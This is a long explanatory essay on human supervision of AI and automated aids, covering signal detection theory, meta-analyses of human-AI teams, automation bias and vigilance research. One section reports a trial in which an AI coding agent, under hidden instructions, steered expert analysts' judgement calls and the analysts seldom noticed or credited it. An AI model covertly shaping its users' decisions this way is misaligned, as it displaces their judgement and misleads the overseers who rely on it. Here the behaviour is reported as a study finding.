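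Partners of similar skill gain most from combining their judgements because each can often settle the cases on which the other is unsure. When one is much better, the weaker partner's opinion is rarely strong enough to justify changing the stronger one's verdict. An ideal supervisor with a d' of 1, working with an aid with a d' of 2, would override only 12% of the aid's errors and 1.5% of its right answers, assuming that half of all cases are problems and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. This supervisor would seem inattentive if judged by the share of errors caught, but one with the same d' who tried to catch more would make the joint result worse.

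Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, turn this idea into a measure of how much a person contributes. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about the person's final choice that remains once the aid's output is known. It is 100% if the person ignores the aid and zero if the person always follows it. For the ideal supervisor with a d' of 1, it is about 69% with an aid of equal skill, 20% with an aid with a d' of 2, and 2% with an aid with a d' of 3. In their two laboratory experiments, participants who were poor at the task and had a far better aid relied on it too little, and so contributed more to the decision than they should have.

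### Giving an aid the right weight

A person and an aid can reach Meyer and Kuchar's maximum only if the person knows how good the aid is and weighs its output accordingly. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants adjusted to the quality of an aid, but by less than they should have. They gave too little weight to good aids and kept responding to aids whose output was unrelated to the truth.

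The table shows how much this habit lowers accuracy. The person has a d' of 1 and, working alone, is right 69.1% of the time. The third column is for a person who weighs each aid perfectly, and the last is for one who treats every aid as if its d' were 1.

| Aid's d' | Aid alone | Joint, with ideal weight | Joint, with the same weight for every aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
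| 1 | 69.1% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 86.9% |

In the last column, a better aid always produces a better joint result, so an organisation that compares its staff before and after buying the aid will see steady improvement. But as the aid gets better, the pair falls further behind the aid alone. Adding the person to the strongest aid gains about three correct answers in 10,000 cases with the ideal weight, but loses more than 600 with the habitual weight.

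When the partners differ in skill, the pair beats its better member only within a narrow range of trust. For the pair to beat the aid with a d' of 2, the person has to move the threshold at least 70% as far as the ideal. A person who moves it only half as far as the ideal gets 82.3% right, less than the aid would alone. Trusting that aid too much barely lowers accuracy, which falls only towards the aid's own score. A person who gives the weak aid more than about twice the ideal weight does worse than with no aid. When the partners are equally skilled, any mixture of their judgements improves on either alone. Too much trust in a strong aid does harm if the aid starts to fail, and a person who has stopped checking it may not notice.

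Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, tested whether people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Their 127 participants looked for a signal with and without help from a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid between participants, and compared the aided results with those of an optimal strategy. Participants did worse than this strategy in every condition, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when a person should rely on the aid most. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their reliance enough when the aid improves or their own task gets harder, which is the mistake in the last column of the table.

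A randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays found something similar. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of separating diseased from healthy cases, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who described the study in a lecture summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, attributed this to the radiologists giving the AI's output too little weight.

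### Errors that person and aid share

These calculations assume that the person and the aid make unrelated mistakes, so they overestimate how well the two perform together. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the person and the aid often work from correlated information. A blurred image is hard for both to interpret, and an aid trained on clinicians' labels may have learned the clinicians' mistakes.

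For two equally good partners whose random errors have a correlation of ρ, the highest combined d' is d' × √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where d' is each partner's own. If each has a d' of 1, the maximum is 1.41 when their errors are uncorrelated, 1.15 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1 when their errors are perfectly correlated. Unequal partners can gain less. At a correlation of 0.5, a person with a d' of 1 adds nothing to the full score of an aid with a d' of 2, however carefully the person weighs that score.

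Two of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analyse used real AI tools, and the overlap between the person's errors and the aid's differed greatly between them. Clinicians reading spinal X-rays were wrong at first on 21% of the cases that the aid got right and 22% of those it got wrong. Their errors were therefore practically unrelated to the aid's, and the pair did nine points better than the clinicians alone. Endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions were wrong at first on 14% of the cases that the aid got right and 48% of those it got wrong, so they would still have been wrong on nearly half of the aid's errors if they had kept to their first answer. The pair did better than the endoscopists alone, but by only three points.

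When a supervisor and an aid make different errors, combining their judgements can improve accuracy, but the supervisor still has to use the aid's advice. The radiologists reading knee scans also made mistakes that were nearly unrelated to the aid's, but they lost this advantage by sticking to their first answers. By contrast, a team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that physicians and language models make different mistakes, and that combining the two gave the most accurate diagnoses, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

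A person who sees the aid's answer before forming an opinion may adopt errors that they would not have made alone. Some workflows therefore withhold the aid's answer until the person has formed an opinion.

### A hundred experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the broadest test of whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers they kept, out of 5,126, contained 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation, which gives a measure called Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

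On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Dropping any single experiment or paper left this second average between −0.28 and −0.19.

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with research by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

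| Task | People alone | AI alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Signal detection theory offers a further explanation. People who were right 55% of the time on a question with two answers were barely better than chance, so they would have done best to accept the AI's verdict almost every time. In the bird task, people and the AI had similar skill, and the theory predicts the largest gains in that case.

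The theory alone does not explain why it matters which partner is better, because Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives the same result when the two sensitivities are swapped. But in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision. If people generally lean towards their own judgement, this does little harm when they are the better partner and a great deal when the AI is. That would produce the split even if people who were good at a task had no special insight into the AI's mistakes.

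Researchers have often tried to help people judge an AI's output by showing an explanation or a confidence level with it. Neither made a significant difference on average in the meta-analysis. Particular displays may still help in particular tasks, since an average over many designs can hide both good and bad ones.

The kind of task mattered more. When people chose among fixed options, the pair did worse, with a g of −0.27. When they produced something, such as a text or an image, the average g was 0.19, although the 34 comparisons of this type were too few to rule out zero. A physician who edits a draft can keep its good parts, which a supervisor who overrides a yes-or-no verdict cannot do. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* gives an example from intensive care, in which 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life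 care for medical validity. Of the ratings for drafts revised by physicians, 85% were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for unrevised AI drafts.

A hospital or an air force can take only limited guidance from these averages. The results varied widely between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only part of the variation. Many participants were online workers who had no stake in the outcome and little time to learn how the AI behaved. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines all 74 papers and argues that most experiments lacked design features that would have let people learn. The comparison is also slightly harsh on the human–AI pairs, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be partly luck.

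Accuracy is also often the wrong measure. In the preprint of the meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues note that including people in work such as radiology may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average. Most of the experiments counted all errors equally, so few could have detected that benefit.

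### Whether newer systems have changed the pattern

The studies in that meta-analysis mostly used older AI that classified or predicted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which gave some reason to think the losses were fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. By 26 October 2026, their analysis covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

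People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Joint results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, and this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work or offer explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways.

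Liu and colleagues reached a similar result in medicine from 52 clinical studies, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians using AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The study's abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, adds that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. This would be expected if a person's gain over working alone depends mainly on how much better the aid performs than that person.

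In two randomised trials, physicians gained different shares of a language model's advantage over conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, so physicians using it gained about an eighth of its advantage. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system that set out where its diagnosis and theirs agreed and differed, with comments on each. They averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional tools and 90% for the AI alone. They therefore gained about 47% and 67% of the AI's advantage, respectively. Their scores did not differ significantly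 from those of the AI alone, but neither trial suggests that physicians improved on the model.

A weaker person usually makes a stronger aid's results worse, but there are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, which was better than the average participant alone, but people working with it scored higher than either. They also improved on their own scores on questions that GPT-4o could not answer alone. Copying its answers cannot explain that improvement, so the conversation must have helped in some other way, perhaps by clarifying the problem. Meyer and Kuchar's ceiling for yes-or-no aids does not apply to such conversations, because each side can change the evidence that the other considers.

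### When the aid is far ahead

The gap in ability between aids and people is now very large in some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test in which its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

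The override inequality shows what a physician would have to do to improve on such a system. In 100 of the difficult cases, the system is wrong on 17. If the physician's errors were unrelated to the system's, the physician would have the right diagnosis for about six of those 17 and a wrong diagnosis for about 53 of the 83 cases that the system gets right. A physician who kept the right diagnosis in all six would have to accept the system's diagnosis in at least 48 of the 53 to be more accurate than the system, without being told which disagreements were which. The emergency cases are less demanding. A physician who corrected all of the roughly nine errors there would have to accept the system's diagnosis in at least 34 of the 42 disagreements in which the system was right.

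This rough estimate could be unfair to physicians, because someone who would never have thought of a rare disease may still recognise that a proposed diagnosis contradicts a blood test. On the other hand, cases that defeat the system are probably hard for people too. Specialists, who usually see the hardest cases, might come much closer to the system than generalists did. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

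Emanuel and colleagues base much of their case against supervision on the 2024 meta-analysis, and its split by relative ability does support them for yes-or-no decisions and fixed choices. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), two of the four have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI. Emanuel and colleagues also draw a comparison with chess, where an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of human and computer. The interval suggests that strong players could still improve a machine's play for some years after they could no longer beat it.

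## Accepting wrong advice: automation bias

A supervisor who rightly accepts most of a strong aid's advice will also accept some of its mistakes. This is unavoidable when nothing in the case shows which advice is wrong. Automation bias is more avoidable because it involves following wrong advice that the supervisor could have rejected after examining the evidence properly.

### How advice displaces judgement

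Suppose the endocrinologist reads the tool's cancer warning before looking at the nodule. The warning becomes a starting point, and they may adjust too little from it even if the ultrasound looks benign. Psychologists call this anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

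An aid's output, unlike the wheel, is evidence about the question, so some movement towards it makes sense. Researchers measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A pathologist who estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, then changes this to 30% after seeing an aid's estimate of 40%, has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe a weight of about 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. They cite research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the aid are.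 If the aid's typical error is half the size of the person's and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.8. Showing that a large shift towards the advice reflects bias therefore requires knowing how good the advice was.

Anchored people still examine the evidence, but others accept the aid's advice without looking. The endocrinologist might read the warning and book a biopsy without studying the ultrasound again. Checking takes effort and, with a good aid, usually finds no error. Supervisors have less reason to check after each correct answer, so they trust the aid most after a long run of successes, whether or not the next case resembles the earlier ones.

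People often fail to notice that wrong advice has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it.

### Following a wrong instruction and missing a silent failure

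Automation bias leads people to make commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simplified flight task, 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

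On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students without the aid responded to 97% of these events, but students with it responded to only 59%. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time.

The aid alone would have caught none of the events it failed to announce. Students using it caught some, but far fewer than students who had only the gauges. Whether the aid did harm overall depends on how often it missed events. If it had ensured a correct response to every event it announced, and students without it responded to 97% of all events, the aided students would have done worse overall once the aid missed more than about 7% of events. This limit is low because the students were so good at the task without the aid. On a task where people miss many events unaided, an aid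 that caused the same lapses could still improve performance overall.

Experienced professionals also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator for *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits* (1998). The pilots missed about 55% of the silent failures, such as a change of altitude that the automation had not carried out correctly. When a warning system falsely reported an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although other indicators showed nothing wrong and pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to justify doing so. About two-thirds of the pilots remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Because no group flew without the automation, the experiment shows that pilots make these errors but not that they would have flown better unaided.

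Omission errors may be harder to reduce through training than commission errors. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did. People can learn to check each instruction the aid gives. But when the aid misses a problem, nothing prompts them to check, so to catch it they have to watch all the gauges all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to save.

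The most skilled people can also make errors of omission. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. An unmarked scan may have reassured readers who would otherwise have searched it more thoroughly. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but experts have the most accuracy to lose when they search less carefully.

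### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for commission errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

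| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but they still misgraded more than half of the scans that came with one. All three groups also rejected about one in five correct suggestions, so they relied on the aid too much in some cases and too little in others.

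The radiologists had a fair reason to trust the suggestions, because the aid was right on all of the first ten scans. After that it was right 70% of the time, and an aid with that accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. The researchers had given the radiologists a misleading record of the aid's accuracy, as a hospital does if it introduces a tool on easy cases.

The radiologists never graded the scans without suggestions, so the gap between the last two columns shows how much less accurate they were with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. If very experienced radiologists would have graded 75% of the scans correctly alone, the table implies they would need an aid that was right at least 80% of the time to do as well. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 55% alone, they would need an aid that was right only 59% of the time. The people whom wrong advice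 misleads most can therefore still gain the most from having an aid.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan has a similar limitation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

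Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a single error because they include the second group's three cases with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, it averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones by either measure.

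Both groups had the language model, so the trial measures the harm from errors in its advice but does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it. If they would have scored 70% unaided, even advice that was wrong in half the cases helped them, but if they would have scored 80%, it made them worse. The control group also received better advice than any real system gives consistently, so part of the gap between the groups reflects the value of good advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats even randomized trials as generating hypotheses when they lack the comparison needed for a conclusion.

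### A study with its own baseline, and the effect of hurry

Rosbach and colleagues first asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate, without AI, the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had limited time for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because a common DNA sequencing method requires that level of tumour cells.

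The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the aid, but in about 7% of the aided readings, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. The researchers cite earlier medical studies that found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right, so it can make the danger look smaller than it is. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 20% of readings, for example, the experts would have abandoned a right answer in more than a third of those readings.

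But some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. Estimates of cell percentages by eye are notoriously inconsistent, and a pathologist who says 27% one week may say 23% two weeks later. The researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without AI to separate that inconsistency from the aid's influence and to measure how much of the overall improvement came from practice.

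Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did push the resulting estimates further from the truth. The AI's prediction influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew when time was short, so hurried experts moved further in the wrong direction when the aid was wrong. The aid also helped more under time pressure, because it made up for some of the accuracy that experts had lost by hurrying in the first round.

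Experts with more professional experience, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. But experts who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A supervisor who feels sure after seeing the aid's answer may therefore be confident because of the aid, so a hospital cannot treat that confidence as evidence that the supervisor checked the answer independently.

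### Choices between defensible options

In all these experiments, researchers could count an answer as right or wrong, but much professional work also involves choices with no answer key. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts leave such choices to an AI agent. The study comes from Anthropic, and participants used the company's agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption in question, which is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers but the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

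The researchers asked 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the study of whether one thing causes another, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to make four decisions on the way to an estimate:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs;
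- whether to compare farms before and after they enrolled or to compare enrolled farms with others after statistical adjustment;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or to give larger producers more weight.

For each decision, a competent analyst could defend either option, and the choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly refuted it.

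The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without its influence, they would have agreed with it by chance in half of the decisions. The agent's leaning therefore settled about 72% of the decisions, and chance agreement in half of the rest accounts for the other 14%. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity.

Many analysts probably had no view to abandon. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But some analysts who did have a view also abandoned it. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the fullest account of these cases. In the 38 decisions where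 an analyst stated a preference before the agent did, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then dropped two parts of it on the agent's recommendation.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have found the arguments convincing, and a person who accepts a good argument can reasonably regard the conclusion as their own. But a manager reading these explanations could not have known that most of the choices resulted from a coin flip.

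The agent's direct attempt to sway the final recommendation had a weaker effect. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extension, compared with 36% when it opposed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of its influence had come earlier. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

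These choices pose a different problem from the false engine-fire warning. When a pilot shuts down a healthy engine, an investigator can identify the mistake, and an organisation can count such mistakes and compare them with the errors the pilot corrects. An analyst who measures yield per hectare has made no mistake, so neither C nor S changes in the formula J = A + C − S, and a reviewer who checks the analysis only for errors will pass it. But the cooperative loses the analyst's own judgement about which measure best serves its members, which may be why it hired an analyst.

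The loss grows when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that an agent with no prescribed leaning picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. If analysts working alone split evenly and independently on the four analytical decisions, about 6% of them would arrive at any given combination. If they all followed one agent's preferences at the rates in the trial, about 55% would arrive at the same one. Their agreement would look like confirmation from many independent teams, although one system had produced most of it. An agent with no instructions to persuade might well have less influence.

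Analysts' own preferences can also bias their results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examines whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that many research teams had already studied with the same data. It cites a reanalysis in which team members' prior beliefs about that question explained much of the variation between teams. In the 2026 paper, giving two coding agents an anti-immigration belief barely moved their average estimates. Deferring to an agent might therefore remove some personal bias but also make it harder to see how much a result depends on the analyst's choices.

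Anthropic's trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data, in a field new to the participants. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

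The paper also compares these 50 analysts with 11 who chose to work without AI. 新智元 reports that six of those 11 (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The groups are small, and the analysts who chose to work without AI may have differed in skill or motivation. Still, the difference in error rates gives some reason to think that the agent improved the technical work even as it took over the choices.

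### When deferring is rational

That comparison supports one reply to research on automation bias, which is that people defer to aids because doing so usually works. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial of its own AI agent for sorting suspected phishing emails. The agent improved the accuracy of security analysts' verdicts by 77% compared with a control group. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Some analysts and radiologists surely followed wrong advice, but the benefits outweighed the harm on these measures.

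Signal detection theory also supports the reply, because even an ideal supervisor follows most of the wrong advice from an aid much more sensitive than the supervisor. A high rate of commission errors alone therefore does not show that people are behaving irrationally.

Checking also costs time. Let e be the probability that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, K the harm that correcting it prevents and c the cost of the check. If checking never leads the person to reject right advice, it is worthwhile when

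e × d × K > c.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, a check reveals half of its errors, and each error takes ten hours to repair. Each check then saves an average of 15 minutes of repair work. If a check takes an hour, a sensible supervisor accepts the advice unchecked.

By the same reasoning, deferring is a mistake when good evidence is easy to check. Skitka's students knew the gauges were always right and could read one at a glance, so even a small chance of a wrong instruction justified looking. The pilots with the false fire warning had other engine indicators in front of them, and an unnecessary engine shutdown is serious. Physicians may be in the same position when a laboratory result in the patient's file contradicts a suggested diagnosis.

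Whether a supervisor should accept an aid's advice also depends on the probability of error in the case at hand, which can be far higher than the aid's average error rate. An aid may be 95% accurate over a year but only 60% accurate on scans from a new machine. A supervisor who relies on the yearly figure will defer too much on those scans, and is unlikely to notice the lower accuracy after they stop checking the aid's advice.

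The person who saves effort by accepting advice unchecked is often not the one harmed when the advice is wrong. A radiologist with a long queue saves a few minutes by not checking a suggestion, but the patient suffers if it misses a cancer. Deferring can therefore be rational for the radiologist even if it is a bad policy for the hospital.

In the Anthropic trial, the agent's record gave the analysts good reason to trust its code, but little guidance on whether the cooperative should value yield per hectare or yield relative to costs. No measure of accuracy applies to that choice, so the agent's reliability cannot justify deferring to it on the matter. An analyst might still accept the agent's preference to save time if both options led to the same recommendation. In this trial they often led to different ones, and the board needed to know that its decision depended on the choice.

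Deferring to the aid, even when rational, removes the reason for having a person check its accuracy. A supervisor who accepts everything neither corrects the aid's errors nor overrides its right answers, so the two together perform only as well as the aid alone, with the added cost of a salary. If a hospital treats the supervisor's signature as a second opinion, it will have more confidence in the diagnosis than the evidence supports.

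## Noticing that an aid has failed: attention, rare errors and lost skill

A supervisor who accepts nearly all of an aid's advice could still be worth employing if they noticed when the aid broke down. A program that reads scans and starts to fail after a software update may do more harm in a week than its ordinary errors do in a year, and a person who spotted the change on the first day would prevent most of that harm. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people keep this kind of watch.

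### Attention over a long watch

Wartime radar operators on anti-submarine patrols tended to miss echoes late in a watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out how long an operator could usefully work. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in one-second steps. He asked them to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which it did 12 times in each half-hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three, so most of the decline happened within the first hour.

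Unlike Mackworth's watchers, supervisors of automation usually have other work and a machine to help them. The machine's past performance affects where they look.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a simplified flight simulator to study how well people notice an automatic system's failures. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. It missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose system kept changing. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

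In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the malfunctions the system missed, whether or not its reliability varied. The people in the first experiment could therefore see the failures, but they were attending to steering and fuel, which may have been a sensible choice. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators sample their instruments, objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Even someone who checks each gauge as often as its risk warrants will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that people looked less often than that.

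A supervisor's inattention has much the same effect on the organisation that relies on them, whether it is a fault or a reasonable way to save effort. A hospital that gives a radiologist a reliable tool and a longer list of patients should expect the radiologist to watch the tool less.

### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists. The researchers added mammograms with known cancers to the normal flow of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30%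 of the cancers. In a laboratory session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, radiologists missed 12%.

Signal detection theory explains much of this as a change of threshold, because people who rarely find a problem come to require stronger evidence before reporting one. For example, a supervisor might have a sensitivity (d') of 2 to the aid's errors on a question with two possible answers, and set the threshold that minimizes the total number of mistakes.

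| Share of cases the aid gets wrong | Aid's errors caught | Aid's right answers overridden | Net gain per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 341 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 30 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.5 |

With the best aid, this supervisor lets nine errors in ten through, which is the right choice if all mistakes are equally bad. Catching 84% of that aid's errors would mean correcting about eight per 1,000 cases and changing about 157 right answers to wrong ones. But if missing an error is 99 times as harmful as overriding a right answer, the lower threshold that catches 84% of errors is best. Relaxing as errors become rare is reasonable when the aid's errors are minor but dangerous when they kill people. It also lowers the detection rate, which the earlier table of overrides held fixed as the aid improved.

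### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, drew on the research on attention and added an argument about skill. She wrote that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but they automate only the parts they know how to. The operator does the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking control when it fails.

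Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor an automated process well, since even a motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, like the autopilot in Norman's thought experiment. Taking control is also difficult, because the operator's manual skill and ability to recall how the plant behaves fade without use. An operator who has been controlling a process knows its recent history and what it will probably do next, but one who has just taken over has to work this out during the emergency. The process is also behaving abnormally by then, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

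Bainbridge noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running those plants manually, which their successors would never have done. The most successful systems, which almost never need a person, would therefore require the most spending on training. She suggested giving operators some time in manual control on each shift or, where that was impractical, regular practice on a simulator.

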